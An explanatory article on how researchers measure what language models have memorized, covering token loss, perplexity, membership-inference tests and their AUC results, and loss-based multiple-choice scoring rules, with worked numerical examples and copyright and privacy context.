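# Measuring what a language model has memorized with loss, loss-based multiple choice and exact-match generation

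## What it means for a language model to memorize text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, widely known facts, and the usual structure of a recipe or a contract. But it can also learn a particular passage from its training data so well that it can reproduce the passage word for word, which researchers call memorization. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find the term unfortunate because it suggests a student preparing for an exam. They use it to mean that, during training, certain data affect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so strongly that the model can later output those data.

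Nobody can read a memorized passage directly from a model's weights, so researchers test for memorization from the probabilities that the model gives to a text and from the text that it generates.

### Tokens and the probability of a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which would probably give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a". To generate text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives the same output each time for a given prompt, while picking at random according to the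 probabilities (sampling) can give many different outputs.

The same probabilities also serve to score a text that somebody has already written. Take the prompt "once upon a" and the continuation "time there lived", count each word as one token, and suppose that the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

- "time" after "once upon a": 0.9
- "there" after "once upon a time": 0.4
- "lived" after "once upon a time there": 0.25

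The probability of the whole continuation is the product, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.09. A model sampling from this prompt would produce exactly these three tokens about nine times in a hundred. The rule behind the multiplication, the chain rule of probability, holds for a passage of any length:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, including the prompt if there is one. Researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to handle reliably. The natural logarithms of the three numbers above sum to about −2.41, which is the log-likelihood of the continuation. Reversing the sign and dividing by three gives a loss of about 0.80 per token. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

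A language model assigns a long passage a tiny probability unless it gives every token a probability close to 1. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate that if each token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 0.5% and a 100-token passage about 0.0027%. Yet they found that Llama 1 30B, a model from Meta, would continue a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* verbatim about once in every three attempts. They did not need to generate any text to measure this, because one pass of the model over an existing passage gives the probability of every token in it.

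### Memorization and general skill

A model can also assign text a high probability because of general skill. For example, a model that has learned to count can correctly continue "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" even if that line never appeared in training. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) call such cases reconstruction in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They use recitation for text that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses, and recollection for text that is neither common there nor built on a simple template. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and answers with all 31 digits. If a model outputs those digits, we can't tell from the output whether it stored them or worked them out.

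General skill can help a model produce the format of a stranger's random ID number, but not the number itself. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained *Hubble*, a family of open models, on data with planted passages. Some of these passages are short biographies that give each person a UUID, a long identifier made of random digits and letters. If a model completes the right UUID and the prompt did not contain it, the information came from training.

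Most real text lies somewhere between the counting line and the random identifier, and Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of what a model stores about a text is specific to that text. A text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. Suppose a reference model, representing general knowledge of the language, gives a passage a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits. If the model under test gives the same passage a probability of 1 in 4, or 2 bits, it holds 8 bits about that passage that general knowledge does not supply. Morris and colleagues call this unintended memorization, as opposed to generalization. To estimate how much GPT-style models can store, they used strings of random tokens. These strings contain nothing general to learn, so every bit saved counts as memorization. The estimate was about 3.6 bits per weight.

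For ordinary text, the estimate of how much a model has memorized depends on the choice of reference model. One study used a larger model trained on a superset of the same data. That larger model may have memorized some of the passages itself, which would make the estimate too low.

### Members, non-members and duplicates

A model can memorize only text that was in its training data. Such a text is called a member, and any other text is a non-member. Requiring an exact match would be too narrow, because a model trained on a paragraph that differs from the tested one by a comma has effectively seen the tested paragraph. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, therefore fix a length and a tolerance, and treat a text as a non-member only if nothing in the training data comes within that tolerance of it.

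Clean non-members are hard to find. Researchers outside a company often do not know what its model's training data contained, so they use text written after the data were collected. However, new text can quote older text that was in the training data. The novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, used as non-training text for Llama 3.1, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and those lines are almost certainly members. Cooper and colleagues had to remove such quotations before using the rest of the book for comparison.

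Members also differ in their duplicate count, the number of times a text appeared in the training data. According to Prashanth and colleagues, researchers agree that repetition correlates strongly with memorization. In most corpora nobody has chosen these counts, but Wei and colleagues set them by inserting each text between 0 and 256 times.

Good evidence that a model memorized a text is also evidence of membership, meaning that the text was in the model's training data. Failing to extract the text does not show that it was absent, because models do not memorize everything in their training data and no single procedure recovers everything they did memorize.

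### What is in the weights and what comes out

Memorization happens during training and is a property of the model's weights. Extraction happens later, when someone gets the model to output the memorized text. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, define a text as memorized if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means, not only by prompting. They compare this to Google Books, which keeps complete scans of books in its database but shows searchers only small snippets and withholds some snippets and pages from everyone. A model can similarly contain a passage that it never outputs, though Cooper and Grimmelmann concede that the analogy is imperfect because a model does not store text as a database does.

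Researchers disagree more about the converse, whether text that a model does output must have been memorized. Morris and colleagues argue that it need not have been, because people can coerce a model into outputting almost any string, most simply by putting the string in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 others, and it reproduced both kinds at the same rate. They still count a verbatim output as evidence of memorization if its probability is higher than comparable text outside the training data reaches under the same procedure. That seems a better reading of the experiment than rejecting extraction altogether, because the equal rates discredit only prompts that ask the model to repeat text they already contain.

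The length of the output matters too. In their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found no universally accepted definition of memorization, but they caution that a very short match may not count. Most studies split a training passage into a 50-token prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a 50-token suffix, which the model must generate.

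### Who needs the measurement

The difference between holding a text and outputting it has become a legal question. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits that assert generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge the copying of works for training, and a growing number challenge outputs. Two European courts have also had to decide whether a model is itself a copy. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court held that memorizing song lyrics in a language model is an act of reproduction. The case is pending at the higher regional court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. An English court found the opposite for the image generator Stable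 Diffusion, and US courts have not yet faced the question, according to Lemley and Cooper.

Measurements of memorization still bear on the American disputes. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) describes the combined litigation before a federal judge in Manhattan, where OpenAI and Microsoft maintain that their models learn from works rather than reproduce them. How far that is true of a given work is only partly an empirical question because, as *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out, the relation between what computer scientists measure and what legally counts as copying is still unclear.

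Privacy auditors check whether a model reveals personal data, and the exact wording may not matter to them. Satvaty and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a training sentence states John Smith's phone number and the model later generates a quite different sentence containing the same number. A word-for-word comparison would miss this leak. People who compare models on standard tests worry that a high score may reflect memorized answers if the test questions were in the training data. People who try to remove information from a trained model, which is called unlearning, need a way to check that the information is gone.

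### Three probes and the access they need

Wei and colleagues test for memorization in three ways. The loss probe measures how well the model predicts a text, since texts from the training data can have a lower loss than unseen ones. Loss-based choice compares the loss on the true answer with the loss on one or more wrong candidates, called distractors, and takes the candidate with the lowest loss as the model's answer. The generative probe gives the model a prefix and compares its output with the true suffix. The strictest comparison is exact match, which requires every token to be the same. Wei and colleagues call these evaluations basic and state that they establish lower bounds, so the model may have memorized more than the tests detect.

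| Probe | What the tester supplies | What the tester must get back |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | One text | The probability of each token in that text |
| Loss-based choice | A context and several candidate answers | The same probabilities for every candidate |
| Generation | A prefix | The output text alone |

The tester also needs the true text in every case, to score it or to check the output against it.

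Anyone who can download a model's weights can run all three measurements, but access through a company's servers is often more limited. A model added to lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, must have functions that return log-likelihoods as well as one that generates text. For models reached over a network, the program supports log-likelihood and multiple-choice tasks only on completion endpoints, which continue whatever text they receive, and not on chat endpoints, which return a reply. A tester with only a chat window can therefore use only generation, which works less well there because a chatbot tends to answer a prefix instead of continuing it. Cooper and colleagues restricted their study of books to completion models for this reason.

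## Measuring the loss on a training passage

A tester computes the loss on a passage in four steps:

1. Split the passage into tokens with the model's own tokenizer and run the model over all of them in one pass.
2. At each position, read off the probability of the token that comes next in the passage, even if the model gave some other token a higher one.
3. Add up the natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-likelihood.
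4. Reverse the sign and divide by the number of tokens scored.

As a formula, for a passage of n tokens:

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The model predicts each token from the true text before it. Even if it would have got token 20 wrong, it is given the correct token 20 before it predicts token 21. In generation, an early mistake can cause errors in everything after it.

Studies differ in which tokens they score. Wei and colleagues divided the log-likelihood of a whole planted passage by its length. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, used 100-token passages but averaged over only the 50-token suffix. The first token of a text has nothing before it, so testers either put a start-of-text marker in front of it or leave it out of the average.

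### A ten-digit number in a 200-token passage

Dividing the loss by length makes long and short texts comparable, but it also reduces the effect of a change in a small part of the text. Suppose a 200-token passage contains a 10-digit account number, with one token per digit. The other 190 tokens have a loss of 2.5 nats each (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). A model that was not trained on the number can only give each digit a probability of about one in ten, which is a loss of 2.30 nats. After the model has memorized the number, the loss on each digit is 0.01 nats.

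| | Number not memorized | Number memorized |
|---|---|---|
| 190 other tokens | 475.0 nats | 475.0 nats |
| 10 digits | 23.0 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Whole passage | 498.0 nats | 475.1 nats |
| Average loss per token | 2.49 | 2.38 |
| Probability of the whole number, given the text before it | 1 in 10 billion | about 90% |

The average loss falls by less than 5%. Two letters from the same bank could easily differ by more than that because one uses rarer words. Yet someone who prompts the model with the text before the number would now get the full number nine times out of ten.

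### Perplexity, bits and bytes

Many papers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.49 is a perplexity of about 12.1, and 2.38 is about 10.8. A perplexity of 12 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, that of an even choice among 12 tokens. Perplexity rises with the loss, so it ranks passages in the same order and works equally well as a test of memorization.

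Dividing a loss in nats by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. In the example, the loss drops from about 3.59 to 3.43 bits per token, and the whole passage takes 33 fewer bits to encode. This reduction is nearly all the information in a random 10-digit number, which holds 33.2 bits.

Dividing by tokens causes trouble when two models split text differently. The Hubble models, for example, use a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while the Llama 3 design on which Wei and colleagues based them has 128,000. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, and a longer token is harder to predict. Take a passage of 800 bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character). Model A splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.49, and model B into 160 tokens with an average loss of 3.00. Model B looks worse per token. But its total is 480 nats against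 498 for model A, so it gives the passage the higher probability. Dividing the total by the number of bytes puts this right:

bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

Model A's loss is 0.90 bits per byte and model B's is 0.87. A tester comparing passages on a single model can use either divisor, as long as it is the same for every passage.

### What to compare the loss with

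A loss of 2.38 alone doesn't show whether the model memorized the passage, because general skill at predicting text also lowers the loss. The tester also needs to estimate what the loss would have been without training on the passage, and researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

The most direct method is to score unseen text of the same kind. If the passage is a news report, the tester scores news reports of similar length and style that were not in the training data, and checks whether the passage's loss falls below their usual range. These reports are called matched controls, and how well they match the passage matters more than almost anything else about the test.

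As Morris and colleagues do, a tester can also score the same passage with a reference model and subtract:

score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model

If the reference model has never seen the account number but predicts the rest of the passage equally well, the score in the example is 2.38 − 2.49 = −0.11, and the losses on everything except the number cancel out. Such a reference model is hard to find in practice. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of reference models, and most performed poorly. A good one needs training data of the same kind as the tested model's but largely separate from it. Developers who collect text from the web tend to collect the same pages, so the reference model may well have seen the passage too.

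A correction that needs less compute divides the loss by the passage's size after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program. Suppose two passages both have a loss of 1.0, but one is a table of near-identical rows that compresses to 200 bytes and the other is prose that compresses to 500 bytes. Their scores are 0.005 and 0.002. The prose has the lower score, so it looks more like training text. This makes sense because repetition within the passage is a less likely explanation for its low loss. If the loss is an average per token, the scores are comparable only between passages of similar length, because compressed size grows with length and the average doesn't.

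Zlib finds strings that repeat within the passage and uses no knowledge of English, so it can't correct for a cliché or a well-known fact. It is also a noisy measure on short texts. In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 240,000 sequences from the training data of OLMo-1B, a small open model, and compared how much each one compressed with how accurately the model continued it. The correlation was only around 0.6. They attribute this to the small sample of language in any one passage, since 50 tokens cover about 0.1% of that model's vocabulary.

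Min-K% keeps only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, such as the bottom 20%, and averages the loss over those. The reasoning is that most tokens in any text are easy to predict, so they add little except noise, while an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words that training would have made more probable. Whether this helps depends on where the memorized material is. It doesn't help in the account-number example, because each digit has a loss of 2.30 nats even before the model memorizes it, while every other token has a loss of 2.5 nats. The digits therefore never enter the bottom 20%, and the Min-K% score is 2.5 both before and after memorization.

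Min-K%++ adds a correction for each position in the text. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the motivation is that training text tends to sit at local peaks of the model's distribution, which roughly means that the true token is more probable than the alternatives to it. The score for a token is

z = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability of the true token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that the model could have produced there, weighted by their probabilities. The tester then averages the lowest k% of these scores. Imagine two positions where the true token has a probability of 0.1, and therefore a loss of 2.30. At one position a single rival token has the remaining 0.9, which gives z = −3. At the other, 900 rivals share the 0.9 equally, which gives z = +3. Plain loss treats these positions alike, though the true token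 is a poor guess in one and by far the best guess in the other. The correction needs the model's full list of probabilities at every position, which is more than many commercial services return.

### The threshold test and the AUC

A tester can use any of these scores to guess whether a text is a member, a task called membership inference. In the simplest version, which Yeom and colleagues described in 2018, the tester chooses a threshold and labels every text with a loss below it a member. Suppose three members have losses of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9, and three non-members have losses of 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0. With a threshold of 2.5, the tester identifies two of the three members but mislabels one of the three non-members, a false-positive rate of 33%. A lower threshold gives fewer false positives but misses more members.

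To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers try every possible value and plot the share of members found against the false-positive rate. The area under this curve, the AUC, summarizes the result as the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like training text than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the small example, the member has the lower loss in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

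A test can be useless for most texts but very reliable for a few, and an average over all thresholds may not show this. Many papers therefore also report the share of members found when the false-positive rate is only 1% or 5%. That share is the relevant figure when accusing a particular company of training on a particular text.

### Date differences and false successes

Several early results on language models looked strong, with AUCs of about 0.8, but many came from tests that used dates to decide which texts were members. The WikiMIA benchmark, for instance, took Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as members and articles written after the start of 2023 as non-members. The labels are probably right, but the two groups differ in subject and vocabulary. An article about an event in 2023 contains names and phrases that were rare or absent when the developer collected the training data,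 so its loss would be higher than that of an older article even if the model had trained on neither.

Das and colleagues trained a classifier on only the words in the articles, without querying a language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5% and far outperformed the best membership test on the same benchmark. Researchers now use such "blind" classifiers as a check. If one of them can separate members from non-members, a high AUC from the model's loss is not evidence of memorization. Speech data have the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that a membership test reached an AUC of 0.938 on a set of recordings, while the acoustic features alone gave 0.998.

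Cleaning the non-members can also make them differ from the members. Duan and colleagues sensibly removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training data, to avoid testing on near-duplicates, but they did not filter the members in the same way. Wang and colleagues report that a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some versions of the resulting benchmark.

A mismatch between members and non-members can raise or lower a test's AUC, so a tester who suspects one can't correct the reported figure by subtracting something from it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same non-members against two groups of members, one carefully matched and one drawn at random with only the number of texts and tokens held equal. On mathematical web pages, using the random group instead of the matched one raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score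 by 0.31. The largest change for any test was 0.42.

### Results with matched groups

Duan and colleagues ran the first large comparison without a gap in dates between the training texts and the unseen texts. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights, on texts from the training and test portions of the Pile, the public dataset used to train it. On the whole Pile, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.503 for the smallest model to 0.513 for the largest. Comparing the largest model's loss with a reference model's raised its AUC to 0.558. Only GitHub code had a clearly higher AUC, at 0.678 for plain loss on the largest model.

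They offer two explanations. The first is that the models had seen an enormous amount of text, most of it only about once, so no single passage had much effect on them. In models trained repeatedly on the same data, the AUC rose with the number of passes. The second is that the groups overlapped, so a non-member could contain text the model had trained on. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member occurred somewhere in the training data, as did 41% of those in a non-member research paper from PubMed Central.

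Pythia's developers shuffled the training data and published copies of the model saved at different stages of training, which let Wang and colleagues build properly matched groups. They took the copy from step 97,000 and used text from before that step as members and text from after it as non-members, so only the shuffle decided which group a text fell into. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected for matched groups. Nearly every real test also scored in that range, and none was significantly better than chance on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

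The OLMo-Detect results are less discouraging. Shi and colleagues used OLMo 2 and matched members to non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. They also covered later stages of training, when developers add smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Of 15 tests that need no labelled examples, the zlib score did best, with an AUC of 0.68 averaged over four model sizes and all stages. Plain perplexity reached 0.65.

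| Data and models | Loss | Zlib | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, Pythia 12B (Duan and colleagues) | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.521 | not tested |
| The Pile, Pythia 2.8B (Wang and colleagues) | 0.506 | 0.499 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| First stage of training, OLMo 2 average (Shi and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Middle stage of training, OLMo 2 average (Shi and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

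The high figures for the middle stage come mostly from curated mathematics. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the better tests averaged 0.88, and the zlib score reached 0.99 on the largest model. On everything except curated mathematics, the better tests averaged 0.59. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the difference. The sampled web pages occurred nine times each in the training data, yet they were harder to detect than a set of worked mathematics solutions that occurred 1.5 times on average. Shi and colleagues do not establish why. An AUC measured on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to the AUC on another.

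The extra steps in Min-K%++ did not help on OLMo 2, where its results were close to chance, although it was the strongest test overall on the planted passages of Wei and colleagues. Shi and colleagues suggest that the correction at each position removes part of the signal along with the noise.

### The strongest test so far

All the tests above use little computing power, so their poor results could be due to weak tests rather than a lack of memorization. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this using far more computing power in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a dataset. Some of these models had therefore trained on any given passage and others had not, which gives two sets of losses to compare with the tested model's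 loss on that passage.

Suppose the loss on a passage averages 2.40 in models that trained on it and 2.50 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the losses follow bell curves and the tested model's loss is 2.42, that loss is about 3.3 times as likely for a model that trained on the passage as for one that did not. The method, called LiRA, uses this ratio as its score. It corrects for the difficulty of each passage separately, while methods that use a compressed file size or a single reference model can only approximate this correction.

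Under ordinary training conditions, with one pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently easier to test. Ten passes over the data raised one model's AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Tests that use little compute therefore miss some of the signal, but even one that uses a great deal finds only a modest signal in text that a model has seen once.

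The decisions about individual passages were less stable than the AUC. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-weight model 127 times on identical data, changing only the order. The AUC stayed close to 0.75. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the decision on 18.4% of the members switched between "member" and "non-member" so often that it was statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. A correct decision on one of those passages depends more on the order of the training data than on any lasting property of the passage.

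Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on language models, but only when the tester combines the scores of multiple documents. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the average loss is a twentieth of a standard deviation lower for members than for non-members. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the AUC for single texts is about 0.51, which is what Duan and colleagues found for plain loss on the Pile. With 10,000 texts in each group, the gap between the two averages is about 3.5 times its standard error, too large to be plausible as chance. But a small mismatch in date or style between the groups adds up in the same way, so a test on a collection needs even better controls than a test on one text.

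### Weak traces and what the average hides

Despite these results, loss is often the most sensitive of the three probes, because it can detect changes too small to affect what the model generates. When Wei and colleagues planted Wikipedia passages in the training data of an 8-billion-weight model, the loss on planted passages differed significantly from the loss on unplanted ones at four copies, while differences in verbatim output only began to appear at 16. A tester can also measure loss on any text, without needing a question, a set of answers or a suitable place to split the passage. And because loss is a graded score, a tester can track whether the model's memory of a passage strengthens or fades during training.

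The average does not show where in the passage the loss fell. A fall of 0.11 could come from ten digits that the model now predicts almost perfectly, or from a slight improvement on all 200 tokens, and only the first is a privacy problem. The individual token losses would show the difference, so a tester who has them should look at them. In the example, the loss per digit falls from 2.30 to 0.01. But the tester has to know which tokens matter, and needs a reason to think the model could not have predicted them from the rest of the text.

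The tests are also sensitive to exact wording. Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in some members, keeping them close to the original in wording or meaning. The tests classified these altered texts as non-members, often with more confidence than they did real non-members. Someone's medical history could therefore be in the training data even if the tests classify a slightly reworded version of it as a non-member.

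The average loss also doesn't determine whether the model will generate the text. For example, two 50-token suffixes can both have an average loss of 0.1 nats per token. In the first, every token has a loss of 0.1 nats, or a probability of about 90%, so greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly. In the second, 49 tokens have almost no loss and one has a loss of 5 nats, or a probability of 0.7%. Greedy decoding picks a different token at that point and fails the exact-match test.

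The two measures often agree at the extremes. Stoehr and colleagues tested 13,450 passages on a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, which reproduced all 50 tokens of the suffix for 442 of them. Those 442 also had distinctly lower loss than the rest. But selecting passages by low loss instead of by output brought in more computer code, which generally has a low loss. The researchers suspect this is because code offers fewer alternative ways to continue.

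The agreement does not hold further from the extremes. Among the 1,000 passages that LiRA identified most easily as members, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a passage and how probable the model made its second 50 tokens, given the first 50. This is because LiRA detects how much training changed the loss, while the probability of generating a passage depends on the final loss. A fall from 4.0 to 3.5 nats per token may be a clear sign that a model trained on a passage, but at a loss of 3.5 the chance of sampling 50 tokens correctly is about 1 in 10⁷⁶.

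## Choosing between candidate answers by loss

For the ten-digit account number, comparing candidate answers is a better test than averaging the loss over the whole passage. The tester makes up nine other ten-digit numbers, puts each one in the true number's place, and compares the losses on all ten numbers. The text before the number is the same every time, so it doesn't add noise to the comparison. If the model memorized the true number, that number will have a much lower loss than the others, whereas if the model never trained on it, it will have the lowest loss only by chance.

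The general procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a slot in the training passage, such as a name, a date or an answer, and write one or more distractors for it.
2. Put the true answer in the slot and compute its loss, given the text before it.
3. Do the same with each distractor, changing nothing else.
4. Take the candidate with the lowest loss as the model's answer.
5. Repeat this for many passages and count how often the model's answer is the one from the training data.

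The slot can also be in the middle of a sentence, and some tests then score only the text after it. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big", the tester fills in "trophy" and then "suitcase" and compares the loss on "is too big". Both versions end in the same words, so it doesn't matter which candidate is longer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, uses this method for WinoGrande, a large set of such sentences.

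### Filled-in candidates and lettered options

Gu and colleagues give the example of a school question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the filled-in format, which researchers often call cloze, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The tester adds "iron" after "Answer:", scores that word, and then does the same with each of the other three. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all four options with the labels A to D, and the tester scores only the letters. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the tester scores their full text.

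Letters are all the same length, so the lettered format avoids most of the scoring problems described below. But the model has to connect each letter to the text beside it, and weaker models can't. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same science questions in both formats. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

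| Model | Filled in | Lettered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Falcon-7B scored at chance when it had to choose an answer's letter, although it had clearly learned some of the answers. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its score on letters stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its score on the text of the answers was already informative. A tester who used only letters on an earlier checkpoint would have concluded that the model had memorized nothing.

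The highest-scoring letter may also not be what the model would have written. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a question where the model was marked correct because the right letter was more probable than the other three, although the most probable next token was "Zygote". This is legitimate for a multiple-choice test, which only ranks the given candidates, but the result doesn't reliably predict the model's output.

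The filled-in format suits most memorized text, since news reports and biographies did not appear in the training data as lists of labelled options. Leaked exam questions are an exception, because web pages often print them with lettered options.

### Four scoring rules

Four rules are commonly used to turn each candidate's token probabilities into one score. Under each rule, the tester picks the candidate with the highest score, which is also the one with the lowest loss, since the loss is the score with its sign reversed. Let ℓ(a) be the log-likelihood of candidate a given the preceding context.

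- **Raw:** ℓ(a)
- **Per token:** ℓ(a) ÷ number of tokens in a
- **Per byte:** ℓ(a) ÷ number of bytes in a
- **Conditional minus unconditional:** ℓ(a) − log P(a)

In the last rule, log P(a) is the log-likelihood of the candidate without the context. The model still needs some starting text, so Gu and colleagues use only the word "Answer:". This rule requires an extra run of the model for each candidate.

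The four rules can disagree completely about the same numbers. Suppose that A is the true answer, and B and C are distractors:

| | A (true) | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 6 | 20 | |
| Bytes | 60 | 20 | 100 | |
| Log-likelihood with the context | −18 | −12 | −20 | |
| Log-likelihood without the context | −30 | −15 | −21 | |
| Raw score | −18 | −12 | −20 | B |
| Score per token | −1.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 | C |
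| Score per byte | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.20 | C |
| Conditional minus unconditional | 12 | 3 | 1 | A |

The raw rule picks B because every additional token lowers the log-likelihood, and B has only six. Both length rules pick C because its 20 tokens are each fairly easy to predict. But the context makes C less than three times more probable, so the model seems to favor it as a stock phrase. The same context makes B about 20 times more probable and A about 160,000 times more probable, and only the subtraction rule takes these differences into account.

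The two length rules agree here, but they can disagree in other cases. EleutherAI, the research group behind lm-evaluation-harness, divides by the number of bytes because token counts for the same text differ between models. That reason matters less when a memorization test involves only one model.

Which rule works best depends on the test. Gu and colleagues tried all four on 15 models. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a description, dividing by length in characters gave the highest accuracy for every model. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, subtraction did. They attribute the second result to the answers, which tend to be unusual phrases such as "Whirlpool bath" where a model would give "Bathtub" a higher probability.

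Choosing the rule with the highest accuracy may be reasonable when measuring what a model knows, but in a memorization test it gives the tester four attempts at beating chance. The tester should therefore fix the rule beforehand or choose it using texts the model never saw.

Subtraction can also hide memorized wording. Suppose a model has memorized a poem's famous first line, which has a log-likelihood of −5 after the poem's title and −8 without it. A paraphrase of the line has −40 with the title and −50 without it. The subtraction scores are 3 for the original and 10 for the paraphrase, so the rule picks the paraphrase, although the model assigns the original a far higher probability. Memorization raised the original's log-likelihood both with and without the title, so subtraction removed most of its effect. The rule therefore works for facts tied to a context, such as a person's employer,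 but is a poor choice for testing whether the model has memorized the wording.

### Two meanings of acc_norm

Papers often report these results under the labels that lm-evaluation-harness prints, but "acc_norm" is ambiguous. EleutherAI's account of the program defines "acc" as the accuracy under the raw rule and "acc_norm" as the accuracy after dividing each answer's log-likelihood by its length in bytes. The appendix to the Hubble study by Wei and colleagues uses "acc" in the same way, but describes "acc_norm" as the accuracy after subtracting the unconditional log-likelihood. In the example above, the model would be wrong under EleutherAI's definition of "acc_norm", which picks C, and right under the Hubble definition, which picks A.

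The program's current documentation doesn't support the Hubble description either. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, acc_norm now divides by the number of characters, acc_bytes divides by the number of bytes, and acc_mutual_info uses subtraction. Character and byte counts differ for accented letters and most non-Latin scripts. Wei and colleagues also say they followed the program's original implementation for the standard test sets. So either they changed the rule or the appendix misdescribes it, and it is unclear from the paper which. Anyone comparing an acc_norm figure from Hubble with one from elsewhere should check the code first.

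### Length corrections that go too far

Dividing an answer's loss by its length is meant to stop short answers from winning too often. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) shows that this frequently over-corrects, so that long answers win too often. A likely reason is that the later words of an answer are easier to predict than the first ones. Once a model has read "the United States of", the word "America" adds almost nothing to the loss but still counts toward the length. Candidate C in the example benefits from this.

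Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, first sets out an assumption about how probable each answer length is, before considering the candidates. It then computes each candidate's probability given that assumption, which removes any part of the score that rises or falls in proportion to length. It needs no extra runs of the model, and on the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks tested, it showed less length bias than either the raw rule or division by length. It is an open question whether the method also helps to detect memorized text, though length bias would distort both kinds of test in the same way.

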